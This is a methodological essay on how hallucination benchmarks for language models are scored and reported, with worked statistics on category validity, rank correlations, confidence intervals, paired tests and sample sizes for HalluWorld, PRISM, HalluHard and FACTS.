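Liu and colleagues write that the best models fail about a quarter of the time when "cannot determine" is the correct response, but neither example fits that description. Their answerability filter may have contributed to the mismatch, because it favours questions that the supplied context answers unambiguously. A model that scores questions for answerability might well rate those with a definite verdict higher, even though "cannot determine" can also be an unambiguous answer.

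Two examples can't show how common such questions are. If only 20% of the probes had a definite verdict, the chance that two picked at random would both have one is about 4%, but researchers rarely choose their examples at random. The benchmark's data includes the correct answers, so someone with access to the files could count such questions.

The count would affect how to interpret GPT-5.5's 24 errors. If the correct answer was "can't determine" and the model gave a definite verdict, it claimed too much. If the correct answer was "contradicted" and the model abstained, it was too cautious. If it said the evidence supported a claim that the evidence contradicted, it misread the record or drew the wrong conclusion, which has little to do with uncertainty. These errors need different remedies, because telling the model to abstain more often would help with overclaiming but make excess caution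 worse.

The same problem affects two of the paper's other findings. GPT-5.5 answered 80.8% of the command-line uncertainty probes correctly without extra reasoning and 76.9% at the medium setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention, but the difference is only four questions, and the highest score, 84.3%, came from the high setting. They also found that as sessions got longer, errors rose more on uncertainty probes than on most others. But cutting a long session may have removed the evidence for "contradicted", in which case "can't determine" would be the right response.

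GLM-5's gridworld result also needs checking. Its error rate on uncertainty is 0.0%, although it gets 19.8% of the perception probes wrong. It may recognise missing evidence very well, or it may abstain readily. Some levels include questions that have an answer. In one, The Amnesiac, the agent finds traces of earlier activity in a room, and the model has to separate what it can deduce from what it can't. But the category rate combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show how often a model abstained needlessly.

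In other gridworld levels, the correct response depends on the penalty for an error. In Oracle Problem, signposts describe what is in a room, and a notice board lists their accuracy as 80%, 50% or 20%. Suppose a model has only one signpost to go on, a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. Repeating a claim that is 80% reliable then scores better on average than abstaining if the penalty is less than four points, and worse if it is more. An evaluator could fairly call either response a failure only if the instructions stated the penalty or a threshold for answering.

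The evaluator could resolve most of these doubts by publishing a small table for each model, with the correct response (a definite verdict or "can't determine") in the rows and the model's response in the columns. For GPT-5.5, the table would show how many of the 24 errors were definite answers to questions whose correct response was "can't determine". Only those errors fit the category's name.

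## Testing whether the categories are distinct

If a model gets 1% of perception questions and 25% of causal questions wrong, it doesn't necessarily have two separate weaknesses. An arithmetic exam with an easy half and a hard half would produce a similar gap, even though both halves test the same skill.

An evaluator can test in three ways whether HalluWorld's categories are as distinct as Liu and colleagues suggest:

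- Present both categories in the same input format and see whether the gap between them remains.
- Compare how a category ranks the same models in different settings.
- Apply a remedy and see whether it changes one category's rate but not another's.

### Category or input format?

HalluWorld's gridworld levels come in three input formats. One lists the visible objects, and another draws a map out of characters. The third, which Liu and colleagues call the memory format, combines the two and adds earlier observations. All nine causal levels use only the memory format, and none of the six perception levels use it. The format is therefore a *confound*, a second difference between the causal and perception levels that could explain the gap in their scores.

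| Model | Perception | Causal | Object list | Map | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with thinking | 0.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 27.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4% | 47.4% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 35.5% |

All 15 models have an error rate at least 8 points higher in the memory format than with the object list. But nine of the 13 levels that use only the memory format are causal levels, so the causal and memory-format columns largely count the same errors. The table can't show whether the causal questions or the memory format caused them.

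Results on some levels suggest that the questions themselves affect the error rate. One pair of causal levels without a notice board shares a layout and format and differs only in whether a gate stays open after the agent triggers it. GPT-4o got 56.2% of the questions wrong when the gate stayed open and 8.8% when it locked again. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on Flood Room, which also uses the memory format. The format alone therefore doesn't make a level hard, although it could still add some errors to every causal level.

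#### Format comparisons during navigation

Liu and colleagues ran 30 levels in more than one format, including an object list and a map, with models answering questions while an agent moved through the level. The list produced fewer errors than the map on five of the six perception levels. The reported average margin on those five is 14.3 points, but the listed margins of 21.5, 17.2, 6.6, 5.5 and 1.3 points average 10.4. The map did better on the sixth level by 6.2 points, so the list's average advantage over all six is about 7.7 points (10.4 and 7.7 are calculated from the listed margins).

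Even the smaller shift, 7.7 points, is large for a change that leaves the facts the same. In the main gridworld test, 10 of the 15 models have perception rates of 10% or less, so a shift of that size could reorder most of them.

On the causal levels, the memory format produced fewer errors than the map on five of eight, and where the map did better, its average margin was only 3.6 points. Replacing the memory format with the map usually didn't help, which is the best available evidence that format alone doesn't explain the errors on these levels. But nobody compared the memory format with the object list there, and the list was the easiest format in the main test. On the uncertainty levels, the map produced fewer errors than the memory format on four of five, by an average of 12.8 points, so the memory format can increase errors elsewhere.

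#### Settings with one format

The chess and command-line tests avoid this confound because each uses the same format for perception and causal questions. In chess without the FEN, the causal rate is higher than the perception rate for 14 of the 18 models. In the command-line test, it is higher for only three of 13 models, lower for nine and equal for one. In the gridworld, it is higher for 14 of 15.

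So the large gap in the gridworld isn't a general difference between perceiving and reasoning about causes. The chess and command-line comparisons are both imperfect, however, because one of the chess causal questions requires a number as its answer, which is harder to guess than a yes or no, and a filter removed the easier command-line questions.

The clean solution is to run every gridworld level in every format and compare the categories within each one:

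category gap = average over formats of (causal rate − perception rate)

The benchmark's software already lets an evaluator choose the format for each run. If GPT-5.5's gap of 25 points shrank to 5 in this comparison, most of the gap would have come from the format. If the gap were large in one format and small in another, a single causal rate would be misleading, and the evaluator would have to report the formats separately.

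### Do the categories rank models consistently?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for whether a trait such as anxiety is more than a by-product of the questionnaire that measures it. Two different measures of the same trait should agree, and more closely than measures of two different traits that use the same method. By this test, HalluWorld's causal questions should rank models in a similar order in the gridworld and at the command line. Those two rankings should also agree more closely than the rankings from causal and memory questions within either setting.

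Twelve models appear in both tables published by Liu and colleagues. (DeepSeek is excluded here because the tables list different versions of it.) The calculation has three steps. Rank the models from lowest to highest error rate in each setting, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the causal category, GPT-5.4-mini ranks first in the gridworld and eleventh at the command line, so the difference between its ranks, d, is 10 and d² is 100. The sum of d² over all 12 models is 188, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 188 / (12 × 143) = 0.34.

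The next table gives this correlation for every pairing of a gridworld category with a command-line category. All rank correlations for HalluWorld were calculated from its published error rates and adjusted for ties.

| Gridworld category | Command-line perception | Command-line memory | Command-line causal | Command-line uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | **0.83** | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
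| Memory | 0.80 | **0.79** | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Causal | 0.36 | 0.50 | **0.34** | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | **0.76** |

If the categories measured separate and stable weaknesses, each figure in bold would be the highest in its row and column. This is true only of uncertainty. Gridworld perception predicts command-line memory slightly better than it predicts command-line perception, so the two categories are nearly interchangeable here. The causal category does worst, because the models' causal ranking at the command line matches their gridworld perception ranking (0.78) much more closely than their gridworld causal ranking (0.34).

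In the command-line test, all four categories correlate highly with one another, from 0.81 to 0.94. Causal and memory correlate at 0.91, so an evaluator would get nearly the same ranking by measuring either one. All of these correlations are higher than the 0.76 correlation between uncertainty scores across settings, so even uncertainty fails the second half of Campbell and Fiske's test there. The categories are easier to tell apart in the gridworld. Causal and memory correlate at only 0.33, and uncertainty's correlations with the other three range from −0.05 to 0.36, well below 0.76. Only perception and memory still correlate highly, at 0.82.

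#### Small samples and unequal models

Twelve models are too few for precise estimates. The 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for the causal correlation of 0.34, and roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the uncertainty correlation of 0.76. Removing just GPT-5.4-mini raises the causal correlation to 0.65. The models also aren't independent, since seven of the 12 come from OpenAI.

A bigger problem is that six of the twelve models wrote out long reasoning before answering. At the command line, each of these six made fewer perception, memory and causal errors than any of the other models. Even if the order of the models within each group were random, this split alone would produce a correlation of about 0.75 between any two of these categories. The high correlations at the command line therefore come largely from this one difference between the models.

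Repeating the calculation within each group removes the effect of the split but leaves only six models in each. Models still rank similarly on uncertainty across the two settings, with correlations of 0.93 in the thinking group and 0.60 in the other. For the causal category, the correlations are −0.71 and 0.43, so the order is nearly reversed among the thinking models. But those models' gridworld causal rates range only from 23.8% to 30.6%, and differences that small may be mostly noise.

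The chess results suggest that the gridworld is the exception. For the same 12 models, causal rankings in chess and at the command line correlate at 0.60, but those in chess and the gridworld are unrelated (−0.05). The gridworld's causal rate may partly measure how well models handle the memory format. A simpler explanation is that the gridworld's invented rules about gates and floods may be a special case. Either way, a developer shouldn't use the gridworld causal rate to choose a model for reading server logs.

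The agreement on uncertainty appears to support that category, but some of the command-line uncertainty probes have a definite answer. The two sets of questions may therefore rank models alike for some reason other than willingness to abstain.

#### Agreement in PRISM

Wu and colleagues describe PRISM's four categories as independent, and they compared how each one ranks their 24 models. The correlations range from 0.26, between knowledge errors and instruction-following errors, to 0.68, between knowledge errors and reasoning errors. They are much lower than in HalluWorld's command-line test, so PRISM's categories overlap less. But all the correlations are positive, so the categories aren't fully independent.

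A low correlation between categories can also come from unreliable scores. An evaluator can check for this by randomly splitting each category's questions in half and comparing the model rankings from the two halves. If two halves of the same category correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 with a different category is weak evidence that the categories are distinct. PRISM also measures each category in only one benchmark, so its results can't show whether a category would rank models the same way on another benchmark.

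### One general ability or several?

If the same models do best in every category, the scores may reflect a single general ability. Psychologists have argued about whether people have a general ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers use *factor analysis* and the related *principal component analysis* to look for a small number of underlying scores that would account for such correlations.

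*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme models, one in which each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability and one in which a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. Evidence from general benchmarks is closer to the single-ability model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor in the results of a Hugging Face leaderboard. However, scores on two knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, remained positively correlated after the analysis had accounted for that factor, which suggests that the two tests also measure a narrower shared ability.

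Other analyses offer more support for separate abilities. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so the factors were related but not the same.

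*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested whether creativity is distinct from general ability. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. After the analysis removed the part that fluid reasoning scores could predict, one factor still accounted for 76.8%. Creativity scores therefore reflect something that this reasoning measure doesn't capture, which could be a separate creative ability or a general advantage, such as better training data.

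#### Why one factor can look too strong

The share of variation that the first component explains depends heavily on the average correlation. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of four tests correlates at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in their standardized scores. If every pair correlates at 0.43, it explains 57%. It explains 25% even when the tests are unrelated, so the percentage should be compared with that baseline.

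*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 80% among models from April to September 2024, and 64% among later ones, many of which had extra training in reasoning. This decline would be consistent with models becoming more specialised. But the last figure is based on only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor.

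Krakauer also explains why a general factor is easier to find in language models than in people. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models generally score higher on every test. Models also learn from overlapping text, and developers optimise them for known benchmarks. All of this raises the correlations between tests, even if the tests require different abilities. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove some of this effect but leave fewer models to compare.

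These studies analysed general benchmarks, not hallucination categories. If the same method is applied to the 12 HalluWorld models' rankings in the four single-ability categories, the first component accounts for about 92% of the variation at the command line and about 55% in the gridworld (calculated from the rank correlations). A single score would summarise the command-line results fairly well but lose a lot of information about the gridworld results.

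The categories can still be useful when there is a large general factor, because two kinds of hallucination can rise and fall together across models and still respond to different remedies. Height and weight, for example, are strongly correlated in people, but a diet changes only weight.

### Extra reasoning as a remedy

A remedy that lowers one category's rate and leaves another's unchanged is better evidence of a real distinction than a gap in scores. A second remedy with the opposite pattern strengthens that evidence, because a single remedy may work better on one category just if its questions are easier. The unequal correction rates for semantic illusions and confabulations are evidence of this kind.

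Liu and colleagues varied how much two models could reason before answering. The table shows the error rates without reasoning and with a medium amount. The command-line error rates were converted from published accuracies.

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.6, gridworld | Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | GPT-5.5, gridworld | GPT-5.5, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 2.8% → 1.1% | 25.7% → 18.1% | 0.3% → 0.4% | 18.1% → 1.0% |
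| Memory | 5.0% → 6.2% | 12.0% → 11.1% | 5.2% → 5.9% | 15.7% → 2.8% |
| Causal | 19.7% → 24.0% | 10.4% → 9.4% | 24.5% → 25.3% | 6.6% → 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | 1.1% → 1.1% | 41.3% → 36.5% | 0.8% → 0.1% | 19.2% → 23.1% |
| Compound | 7.6% → 7.5% | 15.1% → 14.2% | 2.5% → 2.7% | 8.5% → 1.9% |

In the gridworld, reasoning seems to separate perception from causal questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since it reduces perception errors but increases causal ones. The maximum reasoning setting gives the worst causal rate of all there, 27.1%. At the command line, the causal rate falls as well, from 11 errors to only 10 at the medium setting, but to five (4.7%) at the maximum. Because reasoning increases causal errors in one environment and reduces them in the other, "causal failure" doesn't seem to be a single weakness that always responds to reasoning in the same way.

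GPT-5.5 differs at the command line, where reasoning nearly eliminates its perception, memory and causal errors but raises its uncertainty rate. This agrees with the rankings, where uncertainty was the only category that differed from the others. However, the rise is small and didn't occur at the high setting.

#### Which causal questions became harder?

Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to invent intermediate states when it has to predict what will happen. If so, reasoning should clearly raise error rates on the hardest causal levels. They publish separate results for the six hardest, and the average error rate on these fell slightly with reasoning, from 30.1% to 27.9% for Sonnet and from 30.6% to 29.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 (weighting each level equally). On Flood-Fire Escape, where a notice board gives false times for a flood, Sonnet's error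 rate fell from 56.1% to 38.5%.

The rise in the causal rate must therefore come mostly from the other three levels, Fire Crossing, Flood Room and Forking Paths. The proposed explanation may still apply to them, but the published tables don't give their rates with reasoning. An evaluator who wanted to know why reasoning raises the causal rate should start with the answers on those three levels.

The input format could also explain the rise in errors on causal questions, because reasoning raised Sonnet's error rate in the memory format from 16.6% to 20.4% and barely changed it in the other formats. Two memory levels partly test this, since they use the memory format but don't ask about causes. Sonnet's error rate fell from 20.8% to 17.7% on the six-step version of River Field and rose from zero to 1.5% on the nine-step version. Neither change resembles the rise on causal questions, so the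 format probably doesn't fully explain it.

#### Unequal limits on output

The comparison is also flawed because the models had different output limits. At the command line, thinking models could use up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while standard models could use only 256. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the difference between the two groups as an upper bound, not a controlled comparison. A standard model that has to compare ten rows of a table may fail because it runs out of tokens, and an evaluator would record this as a perception failure.

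Comparing different amounts of reasoning reduces the problem, because the model can then do some reasoning at every setting. Between the low and maximum settings, Sonnet's command-line perception rate fell from 21.9% to 9.5%, its causal rate from 12.3% to 4.7% and its memory rate from 11.1% to 8.3%. Its uncertainty rate was 35.6% at both settings. This is better evidence that uncertainty is distinct from the other categories than the comparison with no reasoning. It doesn't show that perception and causal reasoning are distinct from each other, since both rates fell by more than half.

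#### Navigation

Navigation also affected the categories differently. In Liu and colleagues' navigation experiment, 10 of the 12 models made fewer causal errors while navigating than when they saw the same states without navigating, but 8 made more memory errors. For DeepSeek-V3, the causal error rate fell by 8.7 points and the memory error rate rose by 10.2.

This is some of the best evidence in HalluWorld that causal and memory questions differ in more than difficulty, because the states were identical. They may differ because an agent sees the effects of its actions as it moves but also accumulates a longer history to search. HalluWorld gives confidence intervals only for each model's overall change, so the smaller changes within categories may be noise.

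### Web search and two kinds of citation error

Web search gives another test, because it should help a model find real sources but may not make it read them properly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about law, research, medicine and programming, then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite sources in every domain except programming. A judge model then looked up each source and read the full text where possible. It recorded a *reference failure* if the source didn't exist or its details were wrong, and a *content-grounding failure* if the source didn't support the claim.

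On the research questions in this study, search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reference failure rate from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failure rate from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search removed a larger share of the reference failures (82%, compared with 65% of the content failures), but the content failure rate fell by more percentage points (54.4, compared with 31.6). An evaluator who wants to claim that a remedy favours one category has to check that the claim holds for both the relative reduction and the percentage-point reduction.

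The two rates also overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it:

| Model | Reference failure, without → with search | Real source but unsupported claim, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 45.4% → 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 47.2% → 46.2% |

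The last column was calculated from the published rates for research questions. For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the false references but left the misreported sources almost unchanged. This separation is much clearer than in the original figures, where content-grounding failures appeared to fall from 73.8% to 51.6%. Nearly all of that fall came from claims that no longer cited a false reference.

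For Claude Opus 4.5, search halved the misreported sources too. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and that Claude cited more encyclopaedias while GPT cited more research papers. Claude may therefore have been able to read more of its sources. If so, giving GPT-5.2 a tool that opens PDFs might reduce its remaining errors, which a developer could test.

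The content labels are less reliable than the reference labels. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but 87.9% of content decisions. Errors of that size could hide a small change, but they are unlikely to explain why search halved the rate for one model and barely changed it for the other.

The effect of search also depends on the domain. On programming questions, search cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. On legal questions, Claude's rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0% with search, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. A result from one domain is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works across a whole category.

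### Trade-offs between remedies in PRISM

Wu and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B: training it on mathematics, adding worked examples to the prompt, and using a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows how each changed the error rates, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

| Category | Three examples instead of one | Instruction training | Mathematics training |
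|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | −0.11 | −4.54 | +23.87 |
| Knowledge missing | −0.16 | −0.17 | +17.61 |
| Instruction-following error | −0.25 | −1.52 | +26.59 |
| Reasoning error (mathematics) | −0.18 | +0.18 | −5.90 |

Extra examples moved the scores for all four categories in the same direction by tiny amounts, so they don't help separate the categories. Removing the single example made all four scores worse by 0.25 to 1.33 points.

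The two kinds of training come closer to having opposite effects, which would suggest that the categories are distinct. Mathematics training improved reasoning but made knowledge errors much more common, while instruction training reduced knowledge errors and left reasoning almost unchanged. These results are fair evidence that PRISM's reasoning and knowledge-error questions measure different things in this model.

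The mathematics questions were a poor test of whether instruction training harms reasoning. The model got 95% of them wrong before instruction training, so its error rate could hardly rise. Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction training involves some loss of reasoning, but a change of 0.18 points is weak evidence for that. Questions that the model initially answered correctly about half the time would have left room for its error rate to rise or fall.

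The evidence for separating the other three categories is weaker. Mathematics training greatly increased errors in all three. Instruction training reduced knowledge errors more than errors from missing knowledge, but the starting rates were 43% and 12% respectively, so the second had less room to fall. To show that these are separate failures, an evaluator would need a remedy aimed at one of them. For example, supplying a document with the missing facts should sharply reduce errors from missing knowledge but do little for a model that ignores a required format.

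## Reporting the scores

Two short tables, one for the results and one for the test conditions, can supply most of the information that a single hallucination rate leaves out. If an evaluator tested GPT-5.5 on 529 questions and reported only a rate of 5.9%, readers couldn't tell which questions it got wrong, how precise the figure is or whether it applies to their own use.

The example below uses GPT-5.5 with thinking on HalluWorld's command-line test. Liu and colleagues report rates but not category counts, so the counts here are the whole numbers that fit their rates, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

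| Category | Probes | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 105 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| Memory | 108 | 3 | 2.8% | 0.9% to 7.9% |
| Causal | 106 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| Uncertainty | 104 | 24 | 23.1% | 16.0% to 32.0% |
| Compound | 106 | 2 | 1.9% | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| All probes | 529 | 31 | 5.9% | 4.2% to 8.2% |

| Condition | In this test |
|---|---|
| Model setting | Medium reasoning effort |
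| Source of the probes | 132 recorded sessions on 110 software tasks |
| Input format | Plain-text terminal record, with the middle cut out if it exceeds 60,000 characters |
| Output limit | 16,384 tokens (256 for models without thinking) |
| Counting | One answer per probe, and every wrong answer is an error |
| Weights in the total | Every probe counts equally, so each category has 19.7% to 20.4% of the weight |
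| Overlap | One category per probe, with a compound category for probes that need several abilities |
| Abstentions | Not in the published results |

The last row is the most serious gap, because without it readers can't tell overconfident answers from needless abstentions. If people or a judge model had sorted the errors afterwards, the overlap row would also have to show whether they labelled the first error, the main one or all of them.

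### How precise is a category rate?

GPT-5.5 made one error in 105 perception probes. Another 105 probes of the same kind might have produced no errors, or four. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The table uses Wilson's method, where n is the number of probes, r is the observed rate and z is 1.96:

interval = [r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

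For one error in 105, this gives 0.2% to 5.2%. The simpler textbook formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), would give −0.9% to 2.8%, and an error rate can't be negative.

The uncertainty rate is clearly higher than the other four, even in a test this small. But the order of those four means very little, because they differ by at most two errors. Anyone who uses this evidence to describe perception as nearly solved should add that the underlying rate could be one in 20.

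Splitting a test into categories makes each score less precise because each category has fewer probes, and the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of probes. At a rate of 20%, the margin is about 3.4 points either way with 529 probes and 7.6 points with 106. An evaluator would need five times as many probes to make all five category scores as precise as the overall rate.

A comparison with o3, an older OpenAI model, shows the effect. It made 54 errors on the same test, so its overall rate is 4.3 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 7.6 points. GPT-5.5 is therefore better overall, and also on perception (1 error against 9) and compound probes (2 against 10). On memory, 3 errors against 6 is a difference of 2.8 points, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 8.1. The causal result, 1 against 5, is also inconclusive. (These intervals treat the two models' answers as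 independent.)

### Does reasoning make GPT-5.5 worse at abstaining?

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention. At medium effort, the evidence for this is a difference of four probes, with GPT-5.5 answering 84 of the 104 uncertainty probes correctly without reasoning and 80 with it. If these were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.8-point difference would run from −7.2 to 14.9, so the results would be compatible with reasoning either helping or harming considerably.

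But the model answered the same 104 probes both times, so the evaluator should use a *paired comparison*, which counts only the probes whose outcome changed. Let b be the number of probes GPT-5.5 got right only without reasoning, and c the number it got right only with reasoning. McNemar's test calculates the probability that b and c would differ by at least this much if each change were equally likely to go either way.

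The paper doesn't give b or c, but b − c must be 4. There were only 24 errors with reasoning, so b lies between 4 and 24. The table gives the p-value for several possible values of b. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if reasoning had no effect.

| Right only without reasoning (b) | Right only with reasoning (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
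| 10 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 20 | 0.65 |

Even the pattern of individual answers most favourable to the claim gives a p-value of 0.13, above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the medium-effort result is weak evidence for it.

The other settings don't add much. The published rates fit 81 correct of 104 at low effort, 86 of 102 at high effort and 81 of 103 at the highest. Over all four settings, GPT-5.5 got 79.4% right with reasoning and 80.8% without. The number of probes changes because a content filter rejected two questions about a type of cyberattack at the higher settings, which matters when a claim rests on a difference of four.

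The same method gives strong evidence that reasoning reduces GPT-5.5's perception errors. The model made 19 without reasoning and one at medium reasoning effort. At least 18 answers must have changed from wrong to right, and at most one from right to wrong, so the p-value is below 0.0001. Reasoning may still harm abstention, but finding out would require a larger test.

### Several probes from one session

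The intervals above also assume that each probe is independent of the others. But the 529 probes come from only 132 sessions, an average of four per session, and a model that misunderstands a session may get several of its probes wrong. Statisticians call this *clustering*. A rough correction reduces the number of probes to an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of probes per session, and ρ measures how similar results within a session are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sessions) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.2, the 529 probes would be equivalent to about 331 independent ones, and the margin of error on the overall rate would grow from 2.0 to about 2.5 points.

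Clustering matters less for the separate categories in this test. In both sessions printed as examples, the five probes belong to five different categories, so most sessions probably add few probes to any one category. Clustering matters more in the gridworlds, where 839 probes come from 33 levels. With the same ρ, they would provide only about as much information as 145 independent probes.

An evaluator who has the individual answers can use a *bootstrap* instead of guessing ρ. The evaluator draws 132 sessions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate from all the probes in them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates gives the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator calculates the difference between their rates in each draw, which keeps the comparison paired.

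### Many comparisons and small differences

At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues report results for two models in five categories, with no reasoning and with four reasoning settings. Comparing each setting with no reasoning gives 40 comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

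The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. GPT-5.5's improvement on perception easily meets this stricter threshold. But the correction makes real but small effects harder to detect, so an evaluator may prefer to choose one or two important comparisons before running the test and treat the rest as ideas for a follow-up.

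It also helps to calculate the size of the test in advance. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates, r₁ and r₂, at the 0.05 threshold. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / d²

If they answer the same questions, the number depends on q, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right:

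n = 7.85 × q / d²

For a difference of 5 percentage points, the formulas give these numbers:

| Design | Questions needed in each category |
|---|---|
| Separate sets, rates of 20% and 25% | 1,090 per model |
| Separate sets, rates of 5% and 10% | 430 per model |
| Same set, exactly one model right on 20% of questions | 630 |
| Same set, exactly one model right on 10% of questions | 310 |

Pairing can save a lot of work, but five categories would still need at least 1,550 questions, about three times as many as in the command-line test. With 105 separate questions per model, the rate would have to rise from 20% to about 37% for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

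### One score or several?

Kim and colleagues recommend separate scores, because correction methods work much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. They found that most hallucination papers measure a single error rate, and that only 23% distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty.

Google's FACTS leaderboard publishes both an overall score and separate scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests of whether a model answers accurately from a supplied document, an image, stored knowledge or web search. The overall score is the plain average of the four accuracies. The table shows four of the 15 models, all from 2025. Higher scores are better, and the margins are 95% intervals.

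| Model | Average | Documents | Images | Stored knowledge | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 46.1% ± 3.6 | 76.4% ± 1.8 | 83.8% ± 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 46.9% ± 3.6 | 63.2% ± 2.0 | 63.9% ± 2.0 |
| o3 | 52.0% | 36.2% ± 2.2 | 39.9% ± 3.5 | 57.1% ± 2.1 | 74.8% ± 2.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3% | 62.1% ± 3.3 | 39.2% ± 3.5 | 30.6% ± 2.0 | 73.2% ± 1.7 |

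The averages for o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus differ by 0.7 points, within the margin of about 1.9 points on that difference (calculated from each model's four margins). But Claude is 26 points better than o3 with documents and 26 points worse on stored knowledge. A developer working on o3 would probably start with its use of documents, while one working on Claude might add knowledge or let the model search more often.

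Users also need different things. Of these two models, Claude is the better choice for a law firm that supplies its own documents, and o3 is the better choice for a quiz app without search. Gemini 3 Pro leads overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is 5 points better with documents. If OpenAI had published only o3's average, readers couldn't have seen that nearly two-thirds of its document answers failed the test.

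The main statistical argument for a single score is that it uses all the data. The average for o3 has a margin of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 for its separate scores. A single score is also simpler, since a buyer comparing all 15 models by category would need to weigh 60 figures. Cheng and colleagues say that separate analysis gives the most complete picture, but they use the average to make comparison easier. A single score also loses less information when categories rise and fall together, as they largely do in HalluWorld's command-line test.

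Another argument is that more columns give companies more chances to quote a flattering one. FACTS also publishes more detailed measures for some of its tests. GPT-5 mini, 12th of the 15 models overall, has the highest share of image answers without a contradiction (65.1%). Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose thinking version is 10th overall, has the highest accuracy on the search questions it attempted (89.7%). OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each truthfully advertise a first place in factuality.

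#### Publishing both

An evaluator can answer most of these objections by publishing the total, its weights and every category rate, and by naming the headline measure before the test. Readers who disagree with the weights can then substitute their own. For weights wₖ, category rates rₖ and category sizes nₖ, the margin on the new total is approximately

1.96 × √(Σ wₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ)

For a user whose questions are 40% uncertainty probes, GPT-5.5's expected hallucination rate is 10.2%. The margin of error on that rate is about 3.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the published total, because it depends more on the 104 uncertainty probes.

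Categories can differ in difficulty even when their weights are stated. For the stored-knowledge test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. For the search test, they dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Each test makes up 25% of the average, so a stricter filter on either one would lower the average even if the models didn't change.

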